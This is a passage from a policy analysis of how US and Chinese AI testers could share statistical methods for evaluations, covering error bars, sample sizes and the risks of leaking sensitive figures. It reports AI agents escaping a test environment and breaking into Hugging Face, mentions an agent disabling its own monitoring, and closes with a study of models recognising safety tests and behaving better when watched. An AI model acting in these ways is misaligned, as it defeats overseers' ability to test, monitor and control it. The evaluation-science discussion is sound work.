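
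### Two institutes and one AI model

Suppose a US and a Chinese institute test the same open-weight model on science questions. One reports 62% plus or minus 4 points and the other 55% plus or minus 5, both at 95% confidence. The difference is 7 points and √(4² + 5²) is 6.4, so E, the ratio of the two, is about 1.1. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. The institutes should therefore look for a difference in procedure, such as in token limits or answer parsing, which both caused problems in the International Network's pilot.

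This calculation assumes that each institute drew its own questions. If both used the same questions, the choice of questions could not explain the gap, so the institutes must leave this shared error out:

E = (a − b)/√(U(a)² + U(b)² − 2U(s)²)

U(s) is the part of each expanded uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If it is 3 points, the square root becomes √(16 + 25 − 18), or 4.8 points, and E rises to about 1.5, which is much stronger evidence of a difference in procedure. If the scores were 62% and 57% and the institutes forgot to remove the shared error, they would get an E of 0.8 instead of 1.04 and wrongly conclude that their results agreed.

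The relationship between BIPM's reference object and the Planck constant was uncertain by about 12 µg, but this affected every institute's result equally, so BIPM likewise left it out. Stock and colleagues explain that BIPM's unit of mass "has to be stable, but not accurate" for this purpose.

NIM measured its two cylinders on the same balance, so the errors in the two results were correlated, with a coefficient of 0.73. Allowing for this correlation raises the E for the difference between the cylinders from 2.1 to 3.9, which makes it even clearer that something was wrong with one of them.

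### How a kilogram differs from an AI score

The kilogram has an exact definition, but "ability at science questions" does not. One test might cover school physics and another graduate chemistry, so a model could do well on only one of them without either score being wrong. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in the CAISI blog post *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

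The kilogram comparison also used different physical methods. When an electromagnetic balance and a silicon sphere give the same mass, this is good evidence that both are correct. AI testers who use the same questions, prompts and grader show only that they can repeat each other's procedure. Two institutes could get an E close to zero because they both used the same faulty answer key.

Copies of an open-weight model file stay identical, whereas NIM's metal cylinder number 110 lost about 8 µg during the comparison. But the model's score still depends on the prompt, the tools and the software that runs it.

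AI scores could still be compared despite these differences, because the 1999 arrangement allows for quantities that are hard to define. CIPM notes that some chemical measurements are difficult to relate to standard units. In exceptional cases, institutes can do without a reference value and publish only how well each pair of results agrees. US and Chinese AI testers could do the same, without first agreeing on a model's "true" ability.

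National measurement institutes do not yet fully agree on the kilogram. In 2017, eight measurements of the Planck constant were inconsistent with each other, so institutes still base their calibrations on an agreed "consensus value". They will stop using it only when, among other conditions, at least five of their experiments give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons.

### Metrologists' work on AI

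Metrology institutes have begun to work on AI evaluation. At a workshop in October 2024, France's institute presented work on bias and uncertainty in generative AI, according to BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* (2024). In January 2026, the UK's National Physical Laboratory announced a Centre for AI Measurement. The government contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and focuses on highly capable AI systems, according to the UK procurement notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (Find Tender, 2026). The center will share knowledge with international partners.

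NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that such institutes can provide reference data, methods for calculating uncertainty and independent tests. It acknowledges that they have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, and that their thoroughness can make them slow. The kilogram comparison took about 14 months from NIM's first measurements to the final report in December 2025. An AI comparison could be faster because the institutes would not have to ship metal cylinders. It would have to be much faster, because a developer may replace its model within months.

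*Getting the Measure of AI* (Hoffmann, March 2026) summarizes an NPL report on AI measurement. The report recommends judging AI by its intended purpose and moving from measuring models to measuring their real-world effects. This makes sense for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but it would make a US–China comparison harder, because the two countries may use the same model in different ways.

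NIST's online Metrology Center has a public catalogue of AI metrics and test methods, including C-Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark. Each entry has a short definition. People can propose new entries through a free GitHub account, and NIST publishes the review discussions. Listing an entry does not mean NIST endorses it. The catalogue could help two laboratories check that they mean the same thing by a term such as "attack success rate".

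In another NIST program, the AI Technology Evaluation, some participants submit private datasets and others submit models. NIST then tests the models with the same metrics and keeps the data out of their training. NIST has a central role, much like BIPM's in the kilogram comparison, but it is a US agency, so Chinese developers might not want to send it unreleased models. For an open-weight model, each country could run the test itself. They would need a neutral body only to collect both sets of scores before either side saw the other's.

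## What shared methods reveal about a country

NIM and NIST could publish their kilogram results in detail because the mass of a metal cylinder is not secret. The questions and results of an AI test may be secret, so the risk in sharing methods between US and Chinese testers depends on how much a rival could work out about those questions and results from the methods alone.

### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

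In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe four risks of joint work on AI safety:

- It could advance AI everywhere. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, so joint research could bring harmful abilities closer for everyone.
- It could advance the rival. A country that leads in AI could lose some of its lead by sharing knowledge or equipment.
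- It could expose sensitive information about other technology. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, might need details of those networks.
- It could create openings for harm. A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They then rated four areas of work against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Creates openings for harm |
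|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used. Infrastructure means shared computers and software.

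Protocols get the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly record what all sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because a partner could learn the specialist knowledge behind tests in fields such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the techniques testers often use to get better performance out of a model. Joint testing can also give a rival access to the model itself.

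Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could still work together on some parts of evaluation. One is the reliability of tests, including how to detect benchmark questions that have leaked into a model's training data. Another is the "science of evaluation", meaning its theoretical basis, which they consider less likely to reveal information about current systems. They add that making tests of harmless abilities more robust may not help a rival catch up.

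A rule for calculating error bars is a protocol, but it concerns evaluation, and the paper does not rate such rules separately. They seem to belong with protocols as long as nobody attaches results to them. Two governments that used the same formula at home would be pursuing a common goal in parallel, which Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. Neither would access the other's systems, so there would be few opportunities for harm.

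The ratings are the researchers' judgements, supported by reasons and examples rather than measurements. They are more useful for ranking the four areas than for showing that any of them is safe.

Rivals have shared safety methods before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries wanted to prevent accidents and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A textbook statistical formula can also easily be explained without giving away secrets.

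### What experts can discuss without leaks

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that would be safe to discuss in "track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings between people outside government. They wanted subjects that would not spread knowledge that would help a rival build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable a country's systems already were.

Many topics passed, provided that participants kept to public information. They included lessons from testing models for dangerous abilities, the level of access outside auditors need, and ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The list does not name statistics, but it fits easily among the best practices for testing.

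In considering whether to share the technical details of tests, Guest and Williams distinguish offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server its developer does not control. They advise against sharing details of tests for offensive abilities. Testers often prompt or retrain a model to bring out the ability they are looking for, so advice on testing can also show how to acquire that ability. A country may also prefer that its rival be bad at measuring the rival's own offensive abilities, because the rival would then find it harder to plan their use.

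Better error bars would help China's military testers as well as its safety institutes. This is an argument against sharing even pure statistics, but a weak one for methods that any statistician can look up. Chinese drug companies, for example, already plan trials with the same sample-size rule.

Guest and Williams considered tests of evasion safer to share because they found it hard to imagine a rival using a model's ability to escape oversight as a weapon. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform, which makes the distinction between escaping and attacking look less clear.

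Even a harmless remark can reveal something about a country's models. If an institute mentions that it has begun testing for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its country's models are close to having it. If its experts keep bringing up AI-designed biological weapons, listeners may suspect, rightly or wrongly, recent progress in that area. Some advice on testing is useful only to people who have a model above a certain level, so offering it implies having such a model.

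Asking how to calculate the standard error for 200 right-or-wrong answers reveals nothing sensitive, but asking how to calculate an interval for an agent that keeps disabling its own monitoring suggests that somebody has such an agent.

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials value AI safety talks for insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, so they may prefer to exchange prepared documents rather than let their experts talk freely.

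It is less clear how much harm such leaks would do. A rival that learned of a weakness could target it, and one that learned it was ahead might act more boldly. But countries sometimes disclose their abilities on purpose, as in arms control, to make a surprise attack seem less likely. Guest and Williams also cite two mathematical models of AI races. In the older one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, while in the newer one this happens only if a small lead in performance greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

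### The argument for low sensitivity

The case for sharing statistical methods is that a formula is the same whatever testers apply it to, much of the guidance is already public, and a country can use a method without disclosing any scores or test questions.

The first step is true of the formulas themselves. Testers calculate a standard error the same way for questions about railway timetables and questions about nerve agents, so a person can't learn anything about the subject of the test from the formula.

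The choice of formula can reveal more. HiBayES suits tests with few and expensive results, so a government that wanted to discuss only such methods would suggest that it runs tests of this kind. Bayesian methods also need a prior, which can include results from earlier tests. If US testers proposed a prior for a secret cyber test "as if from 6 successes in 10 earlier attempts", Chinese readers could reasonably suspect that an American model had already succeeded 6 times out of 10. A vague prior, which assigns equal probability to all success rates, would avoid this.

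The second step is also mostly right. NIST AI 800-3, the International Network's guidance, the STREAM reporting standard and China's two GB/T standards are all public, so a rival gains no technical knowledge from hearing about them again. But that leaves open what an agreement would add.

US export law treats public information in much the same way. The Export Administration Regulations generally don't control unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the regulations, also exempts some unpublished material. The rule in *Patents and standards-related activity* allows people to release low-level technology while developing or applying a standard, if the standard is public or they intend to publish it.

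The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped draft one of China's testing standards, is on the US Entity List. An American engineer should still be able to discuss a draft statistical standard with the academy without an export license, if both sides plan to publish it. This exemption would not cover a secret agreement, which is a practical reason to work in public. It also does not remove the political obstacles, and it would not cover everything that testers might want to discuss.

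NIST's recommendations are public, but whether the agencies that run classified tests follow them is not. Talks that covered how those agencies actually run the tests would therefore reveal more than the public documents do.

The third step holds for a country that simply adopts a method. A Chinese laboratory could add NIST-style margins to its internal reports tomorrow, and nobody in Washington would learn anything from it, or even know it had happened. But to show the other side that it uses a method properly, a laboratory has to disclose some completed work, which contains more than formulas.

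### Figures that give more away

A sample size can reveal the smallest difference a government cares about, because readers can use the sample-size rule from the comparison of Kimi K3 with US models to calculate that difference. If a government publishes a plan with 157 items, 80% power and v = 0.2 (the variance of the difference between two models' scores), readers can calculate that it wants to detect gaps as small as 10 points.

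Withholding v gives only limited protection. For many pairs of models, v might plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.3, which would put the smallest difference of interest between 7 and 12 points. Comparisons between subjects reveal more. If the same government planned 1,740 questions on biology and 157 on chemistry, a rival could infer that it wants to detect a 3-point change in biology but would accept detecting only changes of 10 points or more in chemistry.

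The inference fails if something else decided the sample size, such as the limited supply of suitable bugs for ExploitBench.

If a tester publishes a score and its margin of error, readers can often work out the number of questions even if the tester withholds it. For example, if a model scores 80% with a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points, and the questions are independent and were each tried once, the simple standard-error formula gives about 196 questions.

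Some technical figures can reveal a secret score. Suppose a laboratory withheld a model's score but published the variation between items (B = 0.12) and within them (W = 0.04) to help others plan similar tests. For right-or-wrong answers, the two add up to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Here the sum is 0.16, so p must be either 80% or 20%. Anyone with a rough idea of the model's ability could tell which was right.

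The same method works with a standard error and a sample size. So testers who want to share planning figures without revealing scores should take those figures from a public model and a public benchmark.

Pass marks show what a state will tolerate. China's 90% mark for acceptable answers is public, so Chinese officials evidently accept disclosing it. A mark for a dangerous ability would be more sensitive. Suppose a government clears a model for release if it fails at a certain attack 59 times in a row. This rules out success rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. Requiring 299 failures in a row would rule out rates above 1%. An attacker who knew the rule would know roughly how often a model could succeed at the attack and still pass.

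A government's choice of benchmarks shows what it worries about. Some of these concerns are already public, such as the 31 risks in China's rules and the five in Shanghai AI Laboratory's report. A rival would learn more from a sudden change than from a long-standing list. For example, if an institute doubled its number of virus questions between two reports, foreign analysts would want to know why.

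**Item counts and limits** indicate the size of a testing budget. Kimi K3 made ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, so the test could have used up to a billion tokens. Multiplying that by the price of tokens gives a rough upper limit on the cost of running the model. A rival that knew a secret program's counts and limits could make the same estimate and see which subjects get the most money. This probably reveals little, since a large budget may reflect expensive tests rather than serious concern about the subject.

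**Elicitation advice** can directly improve a rival's models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This began as a simple prompt that greatly improved results on many tasks, and it later became part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A technique that a government discovered while testing for cyberattacks could spread in the same way.

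The benefit of elicitation techniques varies from model to model. When Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts to ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 improved on one measure and Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse. But a rival could try an American technique on its own models with little effort and keep it only if it worked. Elicitation is therefore the part of a test method that should most clearly be left out of a first exchange.

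### Limits for each part of a method

| Component | What it can reveal | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Almost nothing, unless they come with priors or figures from secret tests | Use vague priors and worked examples on public benchmarks only |
| Power rules | The smallest difference of interest, and how often two models' results differ | Set one minimum sample size for all subjects, and take v from public models |
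| Report fields | Little when blank; scores, priorities and known faults when filled in | Agree on the blank form, and exchange completed ones only for open-weight models on public benchmarks |
| Settings | Computing budgets and the tools testers use | Share full settings for the worked examples, but not for national security tests |
| Elicitation | Ways to get more out of a model, and sometimes the level of the model itself | Discuss published techniques only; state how much tuning took place without giving the prompts |
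| Item-level logs | Prompts, test content and a model's particular weaknesses | Share logs of public tests; for other tests, share totals and clustered standard errors, if anything |
| Private test sets | Which dangers worry a government, and which steps its experts consider difficult | Keep them at home and apply the shared formulas there |

With a common minimum sample size, the number of questions on a subject no longer reflects a government's priorities. If both sides used at least 1,000 questions for every subject, with v at 0.2, all their tests could detect gaps of about 4 points, and a rival would learn only the agreed minimum from the sample sizes. Some tests would be larger than necessary, and the rule could not apply to tests such as ExploitBench, where suitable tasks are scarce.

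Worked examples on public benchmarks would address several rows of the table at once. The two sides could run a downloadable model on a public mathematics test, publish every answer, and show how they calculated each margin. Readers could check the work, and the example would reveal only the abilities of a model anyone can already test. It would be evidence that a country can use the methods correctly, but it could not show whether the country applies the same care to its secret tests.

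A government that published monthly total scores for the same secret test would reveal how fast its models were improving, even if it never released any answers. For the most sensitive subjects, sharing no results would be safer.

Evaluators can share methods and still keep their test questions secret, as in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation. The program will start with quantum science, genomics and public-safety tasks that use video, according to PYMNTS. But it depends on participants trusting NIST with their questions and models.

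Technology could replace some of that trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer designed to keep data hidden even from the computer's owner. One country could supply questions and the other a model, and the environment would release only the score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the problem is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between countries. The two countries can share formulas without better hardware, because each can run its own tests.

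### Standard-setting as a contest

A method could favor the country that wrote it even if it reveals nothing. The German Marshall Fund's *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (2026) describes China as shaping standards to benefit its companies and its model of governance. One contributor, Nagino, wants the United States, Japan and Europe to coordinate on standards and develop ways to reject those that harm their interests.

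There is some evidence for this concern. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) cites a press report that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings were told to vote for a Huawei proposal, which broke the standards bodies' rules. The paper also describes a loophole in world trade rules, which require countries to use international standards rather than their own. China can push a domestic standard through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with weaker procedures than most standards bodies, and then make foreign companies in China follow it because it is now "international".

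Sheehan and Feldgoise nevertheless think manipulation is rare and mostly unsuccessful. They read 15 submissions that US private-sector organizations, mainly industry associations, sent to NIST when it asked about China's role in standards. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more asserted the problem existed. Some organizations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington. But American standards experts gave a similar account in private and said Chinese participants usually follow the rules.

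Bucknall and colleagues write that states and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests, but that Chinese misuse is "more the exception than the rule". They cite Sheehan and Feldgoise's article for the second claim, so the two publications are not independent evidence. The submissions also date from 2021, before governments took much interest in AI testing standards.

The number of Chinese proposals is poor evidence either way. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) argues that officials mistake a growing number of submissions for growing influence, which depends more on technical skill. Sheehan and Feldgoise add that the Chinese government pays companies for each proposal, which leads to many weak ones that committees quickly reject.

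Countries other than China also treat standards as a contest. In *The geopolitics of technology standards* (2024), Zúñiga, Datta Burton and colleagues find that the United States is becoming more interventionist and that governments in the United States, China and the EU are all moving towards a greater role. NIST's description of the renamed CAISI refers to US "dominance", which would give a Chinese official grounds to suspect that the United States sees standards as a contest.

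A formula for the standard error offers less to fight over than a telecommunications standard. Companies can earn royalties when a standard requires their patented technology, but nobody can charge for taking a square root. The choices around the formula are another matter, because some of them predictably help one side:

- Counting overlapping intervals as a tie would help the country that is behind, because a gap can be statistically significant even when the intervals overlap.
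- Counting the best of three runs would help a developer whose models are capable but erratic. If one model always succeeds and another succeeds half the time, the gap is 50 points for single runs but only 12.5 points for the best of three.
- Testing only in English or only in Chinese could help the country whose developers train their models mainly in that language.

The two sides could agree on these choices before testing, or report results under both rules if they cannot. Publishing the number of successes on each public item would let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

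Sheehan and Feldgoise think the best protection against a bad standard is that most standards are voluntary, so industry can ignore it. This protection is weaker in China, where officials sometimes write standards into regulation. GB/T 45654, for example, is formally only recommended, but it supports the filing procedure for public AI services. If China added a joint US–China method to that procedure, companies might have little choice but to use it. A short technical note would be safer in this respect than a formal international standard, which China could cite under the trade rules.

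Control over the software matters as well as control over the text. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that in every joint test by the International Network, the lead institutes also ran the evaluations and built the analysis tools. The other members had less control over the method, although the records do not show whether they wanted more. US and Chinese testers would probably not accept this arrangement with each other. Instead, they could each write their own program from the agreed formulas and check that both programs give the same margins for the same public data.

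A country that stays out of standards work risks losing influence over it. BIS is responsible for keeping sensitive technology from rivals, but in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) it decided that the danger of giving up American influence "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology in international standards meetings. It described how American companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies because they were unsure what the law let them say in front of Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS's aim was to compete with China, not to cooperate with it.

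## What US and Chinese evaluators would gain

Sharing statistical formulas has little downside, so a modest benefit could justify it. US and Chinese evaluators would benefit from reading each other's published results correctly, finding out why two tests disagree, raising fewer false alarms, and having an uncontroversial reason to stay in touch.

### Reading each other's results

Politicians and journalists in both countries already draw conclusions from tests of Chinese models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published a report on Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen reject the assumption that these models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

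In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were only about 3% behind their US rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. In July, the US and British institutes had found that Kimi K3 scored 44 points below the leading US models on ExploitBench. All of these figures could be correct, because they describe different models and different abilities.

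A reader can't judge whether a 3-point gap is real without knowing how many questions the test had. Under the sample-size rule used for Kimi K3, a single test could need well over a thousand questions to detect a gap of that size reliably.

A common reporting format would help readers on both sides. Chinese readers of the Kimi K3 assessment cannot see how many attempts K3 had at each ExploitBench task or how the institutes combined the results, so they might suspect that the institutes chose a rule that made K3 look weak. American readers of a Chinese "pass" cannot tell by how much the model passed. Testers could fill both gaps by publishing a few numbers they already have.

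### Finding out why two tests disagree

In the International Network's pilot, comparing code helped Singapore's institute find faults that had lowered its score, so the laboratory with the mistake gained the most. Germany's metrology institute also corrected its own analysis after a comparison of kilograms. A US or Chinese laboratory could benefit similarly even if it did not trust the other side's motives, because it could check the correction itself.

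Common formulas help evaluators first decide whether a difference between their results needs explaining. Suppose a US and a Chinese laboratory each write 100 questions and ask the same model each question five times. The model gives the same answer to a question every time, and scores 80% on one laboratory's questions and 71% on the other's.

If both laboratories wrongly treat their results as 500 independent answers, they calculate a 95% margin of error of 5.3 points for the gap. The 9-point gap then looks too large to be chance, and they could spend weeks searching for a difference in procedure that does not exist. If they first average the trials on each question, the margin is 11.9 points, and chance could reasonably explain the gap.

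When results differ by too much to be chance, the laboratories can compare their settings first, and exchange logs of public tests only if the settings do not explain the difference.

### Avoiding false alarms

Suppose the two governments agree that a model needs urgent attention if it succeeds at 50% or more of a certain kind of task. A US institute and a Chinese institute each write 50 such tasks and use them to test the same open-weight Chinese model, with one trial per task. The US institute reports 27 successes, or 54%. The Chinese institute reports 23, or 46%.

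Without error bars, the US result is an alarm and the Chinese result is an all-clear. Officials in Washington might suspect a cover-up, and officials in Beijing might suspect an attempt to discredit a Chinese company. The simple formula gives:

SE of each score = √(0.54 × 0.46/50) = 0.070, or 7 points

SE of the gap = √(0.070² + 0.070²) = 0.10, or 10 points

The 8-point gap is less than one standard error. If the model's true success rate were 50%, two institutes that made no mistakes would get a gap at least this large nearly half the time, so the reports do not conflict. Each score also has a margin of about 14 points, so neither institute has shown which side of the alarm level the model is on. To detect a true 8-point gap reliably, each institute would need about 610 tasks.

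These figures assume that the institutes wrote separate tasks. If they had used the same 50 tasks, and a quarter of the variance came from the model's inconsistency, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, and chance could still explain the gap.

How often would two institutes disagree about an alarm? It depends on how close the model is to the level:

| True success rate | Chance that one institute raises the alarm, 50 tasks | Chance that two institutes disagree, 50 tasks each | Chance that two institutes disagree, 400 tasks each |
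|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 45% | 28% | 41% | 5% |
| 50% | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| 55% | 80% | 32% | 4% |
| 60% | 94% | 11% | Under 0.1% |

If each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, frequent testing will probably produce at least one. An institute that tested a model every month on 50 new tasks would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the model's true rate were 40%. With 400 tasks a month, the chance would be well under 1%.

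More tasks do not help when the true rate is exactly at the alarm level. The governments could address this by allowing a third result, "inconclusive", for any test whose 95% interval includes 50%. Both institutes in the example would then report the same result. However, small tests would miss real dangers. With 50 tasks, an institute would need at least 32 successes to raise the alarm, and a model with a true rate of 60% would reach that only about a third of the time. With 400 tasks, the same model would trigger the alarm 98% of the time. Governments that worry more about missed dangers than false alarms could set a lower alarm level or treat an inconclusive result as a reason to test again at once.

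This matters for the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described the proposal as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of each country promptly alerting the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) pointed out that the public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

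Neither government has said that a test score could trigger an alert. But a government that received a warning about a model would probably want to run its own test, and its result would probably differ from the sender's. If both sides reported the number of tasks, the confidence interval and the main settings, they could see within minutes whether the results conflicted.

Many incidents would not involve a score. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, the urgent questions were what the agents had done and whether they were still active, and a standard error would not have helped answer either.

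### Practising contact on a safe subject

During the spy balloon incident in 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls this in the newsletter ChinaTalk and warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

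Statistics would be a good subject for building that habit. Specialists from the two countries could each test a downloadable model on a public benchmark, then meet to compare their margins of error. They would learn who does this work on the other side, how long a reply takes and who has to approve it. The kilogram comparison shows that technical contact can continue when relations are bad. NIST and China's metrology institute, NIM, did their part of it between October 2024 and March 2025, while the United States was tightening chip controls and the two countries were raising tariffs on each other.

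There are two reasons not to expect too much from this. The metrologists had a neutral organizer and rules dating from 1999, and AI testers have neither. China has also cut off useful contacts before. Kimmel notes that it suspended climate, military and law enforcement talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

Evaluators who compare error bars would not also handle emergency calls unless the governments arranged it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with designated emergency contact points at the relevant agencies. If each contact point included someone from a testing institute, technical exchanges and emergency communication would support each other.

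### Who has proposed technical exchange

Since the Beijing summit in May 2026, researchers in both countries have proposed that the governments exchange knowledge about testing. Their proposals do not mention sample sizes or margins of error, so shared statistical rules would go beyond them.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a paper from the Washington research organization Brookings, calls for regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. A key subject would be how each side tests models for risks before release, including its testing protocols and red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safeguards). Each side would describe what it does and adopt only what it finds useful, whether or not the other did the same. MacCarthy and Schonander insist that this should not be a negotiation. The approach suits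 statistical methods well, because a laboratory benefits from a correct margin of error even if nobody else calculates one.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment would also like the countries to share approaches to two more sensitive kinds of testing: whether a model can discover new pathogens and whether it can escape human control. Sheehan would judge each exchange by whether it improves safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. If technical details proved too risky to share, the two sides could discuss their broader approaches to testing.

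By that criterion, a formula for the standard error is easy to approve because it does not make any model more capable. Its benefit has to come from better decisions, since it does not make models safer either.

Sheehan also sees value in each side knowing what the other does. Without information, leaders on each side will assume that the other is neglecting safety to win. Sheehan does not expect Americans to take Chinese officials at their word, but argues that a long technical discussion often shows whether people have thought seriously about a risk. A worked example with correct error bars would be evidence that they have.

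Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks the United States and China could converge on "evaluation methodologies", testing before release, incident reporting and risk classification. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Researchers would also get places to talk, online or in third countries, where they could disagree without endangering their careers or future travel.

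Cai Cuihong of Fudan University named model-evaluation methods among the things the two countries could exchange, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai made reciprocity a condition, saying China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. A proposal to adopt NIST AI 800-3 would probably fail for this reason, even if all its formulas were correct. The two sides could get the same mathematics from the GUM, the international guide to uncertainty that both countries' metrology institutes already follow.

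Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. The former officials gave better than even odds of meaningful progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the highest-ranked topics were AI-enabled weapons threats (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The sample of thirteen people, found mostly through one person's professional contacts, is too small to support firm conclusions. Still, the officials' pessimism comes from years of negotiating with China, and it suggests a first exchange should be very small.

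China Daily reported that others at a Brookings event in October also favored starting small. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic than arms control. A short note on how to calculate and report error bars would be such a guideline, although Lewis did not suggest one.

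### Whether each side could do this alone

US and Chinese evaluators largely don't need an agreement to use each other's methods, because the methods are public. A Chinese institute can download NIST's report, and an American institute can read China's standards. Most of the gain in accuracy would come from each laboratory improving its own work.

An agreement would have US and Chinese evaluators make the same choice where several are valid. In the Network's pilot, for example, the UK and US institutes did not define their margins of error. These appear to have been standard errors, and a reader who took them for 95% margins would think the scores about twice as precise as they were. Two careful laboratories could also estimate different kinds of accuracy or use different rules for combining repeated attempts. Their scores would not be comparable even if each explained its choice in a footnote.

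The two sides would need only a short text to settle which accuracy to report, what confidence level to use, how to handle groups of questions and repeated trials, and which fields to fill in. If talks on it stalled, each side could publish its own rules and lose little.

### Precise answers to the wrong question

Another objection is that better statistics can make a bad test look trustworthy. Suppose a model saw 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions during training and remembers the answers. If it can answer half of the others, it scores 65%, although its real ability is 50%. If the benchmark had 1,000 questions and the model had seen 300 of them, the confidence interval around its score would be narrower but still centered on 65%.

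Public benchmarks are the safest material for rivals to exchange, but they are also the most likely to have leaked into training data. Leakage is not a serious problem when two institutes test the same open-weight model to see whether their procedures agree, because it raises both scores, but it would be a serious problem if they used the benchmark to compare American and Chinese models.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better than usual. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes experiments in which Neo Research, a safety-testing laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The test, originally from Anthropic, places models in fictional situations that threaten their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing the test to recognizing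 it nearly as often as US models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80% on this measure. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of the test scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in half of the rest. It behaves well in 90% of the scenarios, and with 1,000 scenarios the 95% interval runs from 88% to 92%. In real use, where it has no test to recognize, the same model might behave well only 50% of the time.

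An older version that had the same tendencies but never recognized a test would have scored 50%, so the new version would look 40 points safer even though it was no safer. Anyone tracking the safety of Chinese models through early 2026 could have encountered this problem, because the models' ability to recognize tests was changing so quickly.

Testers can reduce the problem by reporting how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, along with a separate score for the trials where it doesn't. In the example, that score would be 50%, so readers would know not to rely on the 90%. But this works only if the model writes down that it may be in a test.

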